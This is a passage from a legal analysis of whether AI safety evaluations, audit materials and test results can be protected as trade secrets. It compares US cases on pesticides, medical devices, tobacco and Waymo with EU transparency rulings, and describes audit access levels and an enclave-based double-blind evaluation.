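A developer that stamps every document "trade secret" does not lose protection for its genuine secrets. The defendant in *Rockwell* argued that a company forfeits that protection by also claiming it for information that is not secret, but Posner answered that there is no such doctrine. If there were, an owner would be accused of misuse if it stamped everything and of sloppiness if it did not. The rule is sensible for internal files, but it also means that a developer risks little under trade secret law by labeling redactions as trade secrets when they are not.

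### Whether outside audits forfeit trade secrets

AI companies have objected that outside scrutiny endangers their secrets. In a 2023 comment that Martinez quotes, Anthropic told the US government that audits "can expose confidential and proprietary information, including trade secrets". An auditor might leak something, but so might any employee. Showing evidence to an auditor does not by itself end its legal protection, because Rockwell showed its drawings to dozens of outsiders under contract and kept its trade secret claim.

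Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, product testing laboratories and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems. They propose audits in which independent experts check a developer's safety claims against its private records. A few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarize material too sensitive to hand over. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes its regulators would get the full version.

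Their paper grades audits by how much confidence they provide. At AI Assurance Level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage has an interest in the proposal because he works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes and carries out such audits. But his point about confidentiality agreements is ordinary trade secret law.

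The comparison with financial auditors is weaker in one respect, because an accountant can make little use of one bank's books at the next bank. An evaluator who has learned how one developer brings out a model's abilities could use that knowledge to improve another developer's tests without copying any files, and the first developer would have trouble proving it.

How much an evaluator could carry away depends on what the developer shows it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

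| Level | Access to the model | Safety evidence the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sends queries and reads the answers | Brief statements about internal tests; a list of safeguards |
| AL2 | Sees some of the model's internal workings and can fine-tune it | Test methods and sample sizes; how the filters work and how well |
| AL3 | Sees all of its internal workings and has more control over fine-tuning | Full test reports and transcripts; direct access to the filters and safety training data |

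At AL1 the developer reveals almost nothing that could be a trade secret. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful to METR but did not describe any tests. The partial access of AL2 can reveal more than the developer intends, because an evaluator who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of the model's design. At AL3 the evaluator sees most of what a rival would want.

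Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and suggest ways to reduce the risk further, including accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, logs of every file opened, and supervised reading rooms. Courts look for much the same measures. A developer that used them would have records showing that it treated the material as secret, so a well-run audit could strengthen its trade secret claim.

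### Who owns the test and who owns the answers

The federal statute lets only an owner sue, meaning someone with rightful title to the secret or a license in it, so a company can protect information and still have no federal claim to it. In *Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper* (2025), a metals distributor claimed trade secrets in drawings that its customers had sent when asking for prices. Greenberg Traurig reports that the federal claim to the drawings failed because nobody disputed that they came from the customers.

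An outside evaluation can easily produce evidence with two owners. An evaluator that brings its own private tasks still owns them unless it transfers them by contract. The developer owns the model and may own its answers, but the contract should say so, because the standard terms for commercial models often give customers the rights to the model's output. A transcript contains both the tasks and the answers, so each side may need the other's consent to publish it in full. Ownership of the score is less clear, and the parties would do well to agree on it in advance.

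Redaction is harder when the developer and an outside evaluator each own some of the trade secrets. Martinez observes that SB 53 lets a developer redact to protect its own trade secrets but does not mention anyone else's. To black out an evaluator's test items, a developer would have to argue that some other law required it. The developer may breach its agreement with the evaluator by redacting too little, or face a state penalty for redacting too much. Martinez advises providing for these disclosures in the agreement from the start.

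The evaluator also has private test tasks to protect from the developer. When it tests a model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer receives every prompt in readable form. Under the reasoning in *Farmers Edge*, an evaluator that sends its private tasks to a company with no duty of confidentiality may lose its trade secret claim to them. The tasks might also end up in the next model's training data, which could spoil the test. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. A developer's promise not to retain the prompts helps, but the evaluator cannot easily check whether the developer has honored it.

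### Double-blind evaluations

Trask and colleagues describe a way to run a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. It depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip can also issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so that both sides can check that nobody has swapped in a different program. The procedure has seven steps:

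1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator gathers its test items and scoring code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a dummy version of its material for the other to practice on.
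5. Each side uploads the real material in encrypted form. It may black out parts of its code that contain secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, software certifies that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

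The team tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, using AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in the local context. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's institute, had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a dataset, so neither side had much confidential material to protect.

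The pilot fell short of the design, as its authors acknowledge. Rebuilding Google's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect and the approved list did not cover. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google a good deal, although much less than if it had sent the prompts through the ordinary service.

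For trade secret purposes, encryption in an enclave replaces the evaluator's promise to keep the model's weights confidential, because the developer never hands them over. AVERI did read the model's answers, though, so an evaluator in its position still needs a confidentiality agreement covering those. An enclave also does not help with an audit of internal reports and decision records, because people have to read them.

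A court is unlikely to require an enclave today. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, but Trask and colleagues found that the legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Under Posner's reasoning, a court could require an enclave if that work became much easier, because omitting an easy precaution is harder to excuse.

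## How US law has treated safety data in other industries

Makers of pesticides, medical devices, cigarettes and driverless cars have gone to court in the United States to keep product information from the public. Their cases are the closest guide to how judges might treat AI evaluations. The main ones were about whether to make public the information a company had given, or was about to give, to a government agency, not about theft by a rival. Judges in those cases often apply a different test from the one in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, so a ruling that a safety study was or was not a "trade secret" may not hold under that Act.

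The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers two kinds of information that companies give to agencies: trade secrets, and "commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential. The second kind, which lawyers usually call confidential commercial information, is much broader and can include a company's prices, customer lists and sales forecasts.

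If a developer gives test results to a federal agency and the agency withholds them under Exemption 4, the agency has not necessarily decided that they are trade secrets.

### Eye implants and the narrow definition

The leading case on safety data under Exemption 4 is the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). It concerned lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The lenses had been widely used for years when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1977 that they needed more study. Manufacturers could keep selling them but had to report adverse reactions and other complications. In 1979 a consumer group asked for these records, which included several thousand reports of adverse reactions and two memos about recalls of one company's lenses. The FDA withheld them as trade secrets.

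The agency used the broad definition in the first Restatement of Torts, which covers any compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not know it. The appeals court rejected that definition for Exemption 4, partly because it would make nearly all unpublished safety testing a trade secret. It would also make the exemption's second category, confidential commercial information, redundant. At oral argument, the government's lawyer could not name any kind of information that would fall into that category without also being a trade secret. The Restatement definition was also written with departing employees who betray a confidence in mind, not the question of what the public may learn about a medical device.

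The court held that a trade secret under Exemption 4 must be a secret, commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" used to make or process goods. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. The lens records were at best tangentially related to lens production, so they were not trade secrets.

The consumer group still lost most of the case. The appeals court found that the records were commercial, because manufacturers needed evidence of safety to get their lenses approved. Most were also confidential, because their release would probably cause the manufacturers substantial competitive harm. The court counted only harm from competitors using the information, not harm from embarrassing publicity. The trial judge had reasoned that competitors would get the results of expensive research for free, and the appeals court sent only seven documents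 back for reconsideration.

The lens records resemble an AI developer's incident reports, or figures on how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Neither the reports nor the figures would be trade secrets under the narrow definition. An evaluation procedure probably wouldn't qualify either if the developer only used it to check finished models. It would be more likely to qualify if the developer also used the scoring code to train the model, because the code would then be part of how the product is made.

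But the court adopted this definition "solely" for Exemption 4, and said in a footnote that it was not suggesting anything about other contexts. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a link to production. Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018) notes that clinical study reports have qualified as trade secrets under ordinary trade secret law, citing a 2015 decision by a federal court in Florida. The FDA's rules now use the narrow definition, as Meyers and Smyth (2022) explain. The same clinical report can therefore be a trade secret if a contractor steals it but not if a reporter requests it from the FDA. This could also be true of an AI test report.

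Congress had already tried to inform the public without releasing the secret data. Under a 1976 law on medical devices, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind certain decisions, even if the underlying data are trade secrets. A House committee explained that the public would otherwise have trouble scrutinizing those decisions. A system card is a similar public summary, except that the developer writes it.

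### Confidential without competitive harm

The Supreme Court made the wider category of confidential commercial information easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual grocery stores received in food stamp payments. For decades, courts had asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, according to Akin Gump's *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA*. It held 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, that information is confidential if the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), notes that the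 Court said "at least" when it set out these two conditions, which leaves open whether the assurance is always necessary.

The decision removed the reason to distinguish competitive harm from embarrassment when deciding whether information is confidential. Suppose a developer tells a federal testing institute in confidence that its chatbot gave a tester usable advice on poisons. The institute could probably withhold this under Exemption 4 even if no rival could use it. A trade secret lawsuit over the same information would probably fail for lack of independent economic value. A successful Exemption 4 claim is therefore weaker evidence of a trade secret now than it was before 2019.

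Exemption 4 also permits agencies to withhold information but does not require them to. *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (Morten and Kapczynski, 2021) argues that the FDA can and should disclose confidential data on prescription drugs. However, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

### Workforce reports as a test for compliance records

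Information must still be "commercial" to fall into the wider category, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals limited what that word covers. *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* concerned annual reports from federal contractors. Most contractors with at least fifty employees had to report how many people they employed in each of ten job categories, broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity. A news organization requested the reports from 2016 through 2020. After 4,141 contractors objected, the Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports.

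The court considered the reports of five contractors as examples. One of them, Allied Universal, sells security guards' time, and the department argued that its number of guards shows how much it can supply. The judges considered this link too indirect, because sales also depend on schedules, wages, work locations and overhead. They held that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The headcounts met neither criterion, so the department had to release the reports. Cozen O'Connor's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports* (2025) advised contractors that August to expect the release unless there was a further appeal.

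Some AI compliance records look a lot like these reports. A developer might tell an agency how many people work on safety, how many hours they spent testing a model, or whether the board met before the release. These facts describe the company rather than what it sells, and a court that followed this decision might well order the agency to disclose them. The decision would be much less help to a reporter who wanted the developer's test scores, because the Ninth Circuit, citing the lens case, gave records of products' "health and safety experience" as an example of commercial information.

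The ruling does not settle whether workforce data can be a trade secret, because the parties argued only about whether the data was commercial. The appeals court also did not consider whether the data was valuable to competitors. The trial judge had ordered the data released partly because it lacked commercial value, but the appeals court found that Exemption 4 does not require commercial value.

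### Waymo's safety procedures

States have their own public records laws, and a case under California's law involved information that looks much more like an AI safety procedure. In early 2021 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. It marked the application confidential. That October, someone asked the department for a copy.

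The department let Waymo redact the documents first. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reports that the redactions covered how Waymo analyzes collisions, how its software decides to hand control to a human, and how its cars handle San Francisco's hills and one-way streets. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* reports that Waymo also wanted to redact the department's questions, arguing that they could give competitors useful information. When the requester challenged the redactions, the department told Waymo that it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022.

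On February 22, Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the redacted passages secret while the case continued. California's records law exempts material that other state laws protect, and the state's Evidence Code gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege not to disclose it, unless the privilege would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". According to the law firm O'Hagan Meyer, Waymo had submitted detailed statements on why it needed the redactions, and the judge saw no evidence of fraud or injustice. Gizmodo quotes her as writing that nobody had informed the court of "any urgency in obtaining the redacted information".

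The judge decided only that Waymo should not lose its secrets before a full hearing, and O'Hagan Meyer points out that a court could later find that the passages did not qualify. Gizmodo therefore overstated the ruling when it described it as the end of the battle and a green light for other companies. The judge also seems to have heard little from the other side. The department had told Waymo to get a court order if it wanted one, and nobody had explained to the judge why the public might need the information soon. An opponent could have questioned, for example, how much of a car's behavior on hills was secret, since anyone could watch it from the sidewalk.

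The facts of this case make it one of the best comparisons for an AI developer. Rules for when a car hands control to a human are much like a safeguard that passes a dangerous conversation to a human reviewer, and both could help a competitor design its own. But the order has very little value as precedent, because it is a trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts.

### Pesticide tests as property

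A company can also argue that its safety data are property and that the government must therefore pay for them if it publishes them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), whose footnote on harmful side effects is relevant to the value of bad safety results.

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the United States has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978 Congress let the EPA rely on one company's tests when considering another company's application, subject to rules on delay and payment. It also opened almost all health, safety and environmental data to the public. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just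 compensation.

Lower courts had already protected safety data as trade secrets. The version of the pesticide law in force from 1972 required the EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, and the agency argued that the term covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Several companies sued and won. The judges held that any data, including health and safety data, could be a trade secret if it met the Restatement's definition. These rulings prevented the EPA from disclosing much of the evidence behind its decisions and were among the reasons Congress rewrote the law in 1978.

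Before *Monsanto* reached the Supreme Court, the EPA had conceded that much of the company's data contained or related to trade secrets, so the justices did not have to decide whether a toxicity study meets the definition of a trade secret. They held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law, which governed the question, treated them as trade secrets. The case is strong authority that secret safety data can be property, but it offers less guidance on which safety data qualify as trade secrets.

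To decide whether the government had taken Monsanto's property, the Court considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The Court divided the submissions into three periods.

| Date of submission | Legal position at the time | Effect of later use or disclosure by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Pesticide law was silent on use and disclosure | No taking |
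| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential if the company had marked them | Possibly a taking |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No taking |

From 1972 to 1978, companies had an "explicit governmental guarantee" of confidentiality, and the Court held that they could rely on it. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might publish its data and submitted the data anyway to get a registration. The Court held that publishing this later data was not a taking, provided that the conditions of registration were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

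The ruling on the earliest period, before 1972, is the hardest to justify. The Trade Secrets Act was already in force, but the majority did not consider its criminal penalty a promise of confidentiality to the companies. It reasoned that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern, so Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might one day favor disclosure. Justice O'Connor dissented, noting that the agency's policy before 1972 was to keep the data confidential. She also argued that a criminal penalty should create at least as firm an expectation of confidentiality as the later law, which had no penalty for most disclosures. Her objection is persuasive, but the majority's view is the law, so a developer that gives test results to a federal agency should get an explicit promise of confidentiality rather than rely on the Trade Secrets Act.

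### Whether the Court struck the law down

In *Monsanto*, the trial judge declared parts of the statute unconstitutional and barred the EPA from enforcing them. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment and found "no constitutional infirmity in the challenged provisions". In a later case about the same statute, a Justice Department brief described the Court as having "reviewed and sustained" it. Some summaries get this outcome wrong. Hattingh, for example, writes that the Supreme Court "struck down a part of a law" that let the EPA publicize Monsanto's data.

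The confusion probably comes from the Court's statement that disclosing data submitted in the middle period could be a taking. But the Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. A federal statute, the Tucker Act, lets owners sue the United States for compensation afterward, so the courts had no reason to stop the EPA in advance. The Court added in a footnote that nothing in its opinion prohibits the agency from using or disclosing the data. Monsanto therefore could not keep its submissions from the middle period secret, though it might be compensated for them.

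The trial judge had also thought that publishing the data served no purpose, because the public could learn all it needed to know from the EPA's approval and the product's label. The Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress but remarked that disclosure is a check on the agency's decisions and lets people work out risks specific to their own use of a product. Disclosing AI test results could serve the same purposes. A hospital or a school, for example, might care about results that are left out of a developer's overall finding of "low risk".

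Pesticide studies and AI evaluations both test whether a product is safe, and companies pay a lot for both. The main difference is that a competitor could use Monsanto's studies to support its own registration of a similar pesticide without repeating the research. A rival AI developer can't use another company's test results this way, so *Monsanto* is a better precedent for evaluation procedures than for most evaluation results.

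### Cigarette ingredients

Tobacco companies went further than Monsanto and persuaded a court to block a disclosure law. A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to list each brand's additives in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), two of three First Circuit judges held that the law violated the Constitution.

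The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's formulas by chemical analysis. They argued that a ranked list of ingredients would reveal much of what the analysis could not. Massachusetts did not dispute this or the lists' status as trade secrets. So in this case too, the parties did not argue about whether the information met the definition of a trade secret, which is the main question under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. By contrast, when xAI made a takings claim against California's training data law, the judge looked for facts showing that the company had a trade secret and did not find them.

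The two judges in the majority reached the same result for different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic loss and the character of the law. The loss could be enormous, since Marlboro and some other brands were worth billions of dollars, while the state had to show only that publication "could" help. He accepted that buyers are entitled to "fair information", a phrase from a 1919 Supreme Court case about syrup labels, but did not think this required a complete list. Judge Selya thought most of this weighing unnecessary because he read *Monsanto* as holding that disclosure of a trade secret is a taking whenever the owner reasonably expects it to stay secret.

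Both had to explain why the companies had a stronger case than Monsanto had for its data after 1978. One reason was that Monsanto had already submitted its data, while the tobacco companies sued before handing anything over. Torruella also reasoned that Monsanto got a registration and a period of exclusive use in return, whereas Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product. An AI developer could make the same argument against a state law that requires it to publish test results and gives it no license in exchange.

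Unlike Monsanto, the tobacco companies got an injunction. Torruella noted that courts do not normally block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation, but Massachusetts had failed to raise this objection on appeal. Because the state waived this important point and no majority agreed on the reasoning, *Philip Morris* is weak support for a general right to keep safety information secret.

It is also a poor match for evaluation results, because an ingredient list is close to a recipe and so has more in common with a description of training data or the design of a filter. The same law required the companies to report the nicotine yield of each brand, which the state could also publish. Nicotine yield measures what the product does to its user, much like a score for dangerous advice, and the companies did not challenge the requirement to report it. They also complied with a Minnesota law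 that publicly identified brands containing certain harmful substances, and with a Texas law that required them to give the state full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets confidential. Torruella thought some combination of the two might have achieved what Massachusetts wanted.

Hattingh worries that today's AI transparency laws could strengthen future takings claims. If a law lets developers redact every trade secret, however important to safety, they may come to expect secrecy and demand payment if a legislature later requires disclosure. *Monsanto* supports such claims for information that a developer has already given the government under a promise of confidentiality. In that case, the 1978 amendments ended the expectation of secrecy for later submissions, so a state that tightened its rules would have a good defense against claims over new models. *Philip Morris* makes that defense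 less certain if developers sue before they comply.

### Statutes that open safety studies to the public

Legislatures can avoid much of the argument over definitions by making safety studies public whether or not they are trade secrets. Companies and agencies were already disputing this when the federal Toxic Substances Strategy Committee received a paper on the subject. Many companies told the government that their health and safety data were valuable property, while the health agencies wanted such data exempt from traditional trade secret protection.

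The 1978 pesticide law mostly adopted the agencies' position. It gives the public access to all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. Manufacturing and quality control processes and certain details about inert ingredients stay secret, but the EPA can release them if it finds this necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, also limits secrecy for health and safety studies. As Torruella noted in *Philip Morris*, the act requires the EPA to disclose confidential business information when that is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk.

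If anything, these statutes suggest that safety studies can be trade secrets, since Congress would have had less need to override trade secret protection if the studies never had it. Hattingh gives two state examples. California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety information about oil and other storage tanks even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would have followed the same approach. To get its protection from lawsuits, developers would have had to publish information about their products, and could have redacted trade secrets only if they were "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

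If applied to AI, the pesticide rule would make public what a developer tested, how it ran the test and what it found, but not how it trained the model. California's SB 53 is more favorable to developers because it lets them redact trade secrets.

Copying the pesticide rule word for word would protect AI developers less than it protects pesticide companies. Congress limited some of the competitive harm that disclosure could cause pesticide companies. For ten years, a rival cannot use another company's data on a new active ingredient to register its own product, and it usually must offer payment for using data until fifteen years after they were submitted. The EPA also cannot give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. These rules work because a pesticide company needs the EPA's approval, and the agency can refuse to consider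 borrowed data. A rival AI developer could start using a published evaluation procedure immediately, without anyone's approval.

Publication can also ruin an AI test. Test questions lose much of their value once models have trained on them, whereas a chemical remains just as toxic after its manufacturer learns how it was tested. A disclosure law for AI would therefore need an exception for unpublished test items, even if it made everything else about the evaluation public.

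## How EU and UK law treat the same evidence

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret much as American law does, but it probably protects more of the results that a developer would rather hide. It also gives testers, journalists and whistleblowers wider defenses. Each member state has written the Directive into its own law and may protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive requires, but it may not narrow those defenses.

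### Secret from whom, and who can sue

In the EU, information is secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in "the circles that normally deal with" such information. In the US, the relevant group is people who could profit from the information. Both groups include the staff of rival developers, but the EU group also includes university researchers, government testing institutes and nonprofit evaluators, who regularly handle AI safety evidence whether or not they could profit from it. If all of them know a way to bring out a model's knowledge of toxins, the method is not secret in the EU, even if a few commercial developers do not know it. The difference will rarely decide a case, because developers read what academics publish and a US court would probably find such a method readily ascertainable.

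The rules on who can sue may matter more. In the United States, only someone with title to a trade secret or a license in it can bring a federal claim, which is why a metals distributor could not sue over its customers' drawings. The Directive defines the holder of a trade secret as anyone "lawfully controlling" it. A developer that keeps an outside evaluator's private test items under contract might therefore be able to sue a thief in Europe without proving that it owns them.

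The Directive also offers no ground for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in their normal work. A safety researcher who has learned which filters fail can use that knowledge at her next job, but she cannot take the test records with her. This answers part of Graves's objection to protecting negative know-how, though a court would still have to decide which of her knowledge counts as experience and which is the company's trade secret.

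### Value measured by the owner's loss

The Directive's second condition is that the information has "commercial value because it is secret". Recital 14 gives the example of information whose unlawful use or disclosure would probably harm whoever controls it, by undermining their scientific potential, "business or financial interests", strategic position or ability to compete. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding.

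American courts mostly consider what a rival would gain from the information, whereas the recital covers harm to the owner and lists financial interests separately from the ability to compete. The transcript in which a chatbot gives a tester usable advice on poisons would probably fail the American test. Under the recital, the developer could argue that publication would drive away customers and perhaps lead to lawsuits, and that this harm is enough. The same argument would apply to the wording that gets past a filter, because attacks using it could damage the developer's business.

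European law probably makes evaluation results easier to protect, especially bad ones. A court could still refuse to protect them. The recital cannot override Article 2, which requires that the information's value come from its secrecy, and a judge might hold that avoiding embarrassment is not a commercial value. The recital also describes trade secrets as information that the holder has a "legitimate interest" in keeping confidential, and it is hard to call a company's interest in hiding a hazard from its own customers legitimate. It also excludes trivial information, which might include a pass on a test that every model passes.

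The Directive's structure nevertheless supports the wider reading. Article 5 protects people who reveal wrongdoing by disclosing a trade secret, and nobody would need that protection if evidence of wrongdoing could never be a trade secret. The drafters seem to have chosen a broad definition and relied on the exceptions to protect the public.

### Regulators, testers and whistleblowers

The first exceptions concern the authorities. The Directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, or laws that let public bodies release what companies have sent them (Article 1(2)). Under Article 3(2), acquiring or disclosing a secret is lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it. Recital 18 gives statutory audits as an example. An auditor who reads a developer's test records under such a law has not acquired them unlawfully, but may still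 have to keep them confidential.

Article 3 also permits independent discovery and the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product. A researcher who measures how often a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests is testing a product in this sense.

Whether a developer can forbid such testing by contract is less clear than in the United States. Recital 16 treats reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", which seems to favor terms of service that prohibit it. But Article 3 covers testing if the product is available to the public, or if the tester lawfully possesses it and is "free from any legally valid duty" to limit what they learn. The duty condition appears to apply only to the second situation. On that reading, a developer could bind an evaluator with early access to an unreleased model but could not use the condition against someone testing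 a publicly available chatbot.

This seems the better view, because the article is binding, unlike the recital. Even under the recital, other laws can limit such contracts. And if thousands of customers could measure the same refusal rate, it would be readily accessible and therefore not secret.

Whistleblowers and journalists rely on Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, which requires a court to dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, or was revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Article 5 can protect someone who goes to a newspaper, while the US immunity for whistleblowers mainly covers confidential reports to officials or lawyers.

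The Directive's exception for revealing misconduct does not obviously protect every employee who publishes an alarming result. Building a model that scores high on a test of pathogen knowledge is not misconduct. An employee who published that score would have a much better defense if the company had told a regulator that the score was low. Without wrongdoing of that kind, the employee would have to rely on freedom of expression or on a vaguer exception for protecting a legally recognized legitimate interest. If a company sues in bad faith on a manifestly unfounded claim, the Directive lets the court penalize it, for example by awarding damages to the defendant.

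### A drug company's clinical study

No EU court seems to have applied the Directive's definition to an AI safety test. The nearest rulings come from related areas of law, and two of them concern Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public access to documents held by EU bodies. An EU body must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. This exception, like the American exemption for confidential commercial information, covers more than trade secrets.

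PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave the drug a conditional authorization in 2014. A year later, another pharmaceutical company asked the agency for the report of the main clinical study behind that decision, which covered the drug's effectiveness and safety. PTC replied that the whole report was confidential and refused to propose specific redactions. The EMA redacted some information itself, including batch numbers, discussions with the US regulator about the study's design, and the method for measuring how much of the drug was in the body. PTC sued after the agency decided to release the rest.

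The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the agency. PTC had argued that the report would give competitors a "road map" to authorization for a similar drug. The court found that PTC had not shown anything new in its models or methods. The study followed official guidelines and used widely available know-how on recruiting patients and analyzing the results. A competitor that read the report would still have to develop its own drug and run its own trials. PTC also argued that the report deserved protection as a whole because it was worth more than the sum of its parts, but the court found this too vague.

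PTC appealed and lost in January 2020. According to *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that objects to disclosure must, before the agency decides, identify the passages that concern it and explain concretely how their release would harm it. Witness statements that arrive later do not count. On the same day, the court upheld the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Bore (2020) points out in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that the court disagreed with its own legal adviser, Advocate General Hogan.

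In the American case on eye implants, most of the safety records stayed secret because competitors could have used them. In PTC's case, the requester was a potential competitor, and the company still lost. Since 2019, US companies have not had to show competitive harm. The European test requires a specific and foreseeable harm, so stamping "confidential" on every page of a safety report would protect a developer much less in Europe than in the US.

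Under its guidance, the EMA generally treats the data in clinical study reports as releasable but considers redactions where a company has used an innovative study design or analytical method. If the same approach applied to AI, a developer that ran a familiar benchmark in the usual way would have little to redact, while one that had invented a new way to elicit dangerous abilities might withhold that method.

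But drug companies have legal protection that AI developers lack, and the court relied on it. Translarna had ten years of market exclusivity, and competitors could not use PTC's data to get their own drugs authorized. A published evaluation procedure would have no such protection, so a developer would have a better argument than PTC for withholding it. The developer's argument for withholding results would be no better than PTC's, because a rival would still have to test its own model.

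The EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation, which did not apply to PTC's report, goes further. It requires a company to publish its clinical study report within 30 days of authorization, according to Bristows' *The Court of Justice confirms the EMA's approach to transparency*.

### A lie detector for the border

The second case involved AI directly. The EU funded a research project called iBorderCtrl, which aimed to detect lies from tiny movements in travelers' faces as they answered questions before entering the EU. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 reports in *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* that the project received €4.5 million. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the agency in charge for documents on the project, partly to examine whether the technology had a sound scientific basis. The agency released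 one document in full and part of another, and withheld many more to protect the companies and other participants developing the system.

Breyer won part of his case in the General Court in December 2021. According to a digest of the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the participants' confidentiality label on the documents was a sign of sensitivity, but the agency still had to examine the contents. It should have released passages on general legal and ethical questions that would arise whatever the system's design, but it could withhold the assessment of this project's legal and ethical implications and the solutions the participants had in mind.

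This distinction is awkward because the public has most reason to want the assessment of the specific system that the EU is paying for. A general discussion of the dangers of lie detectors is useful, but anyone could write one. If a court applied the same distinction to a chatbot's safety evaluation, it would release the pages on why biological weapons are a risk but might withhold those on what the model can do.

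Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest in seeing the withheld material outweighed its commercial sensitivity, which he did not contest. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but, according to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, found two mistakes in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had thought that the public's interest was partly satisfied because EU institutions and member states could ask for the project's results. The Court of Justice held that officials' access is no substitute for public access. The General Court had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, but that duty does not prove that they complied, so it cannot justify stopping the public from checking.

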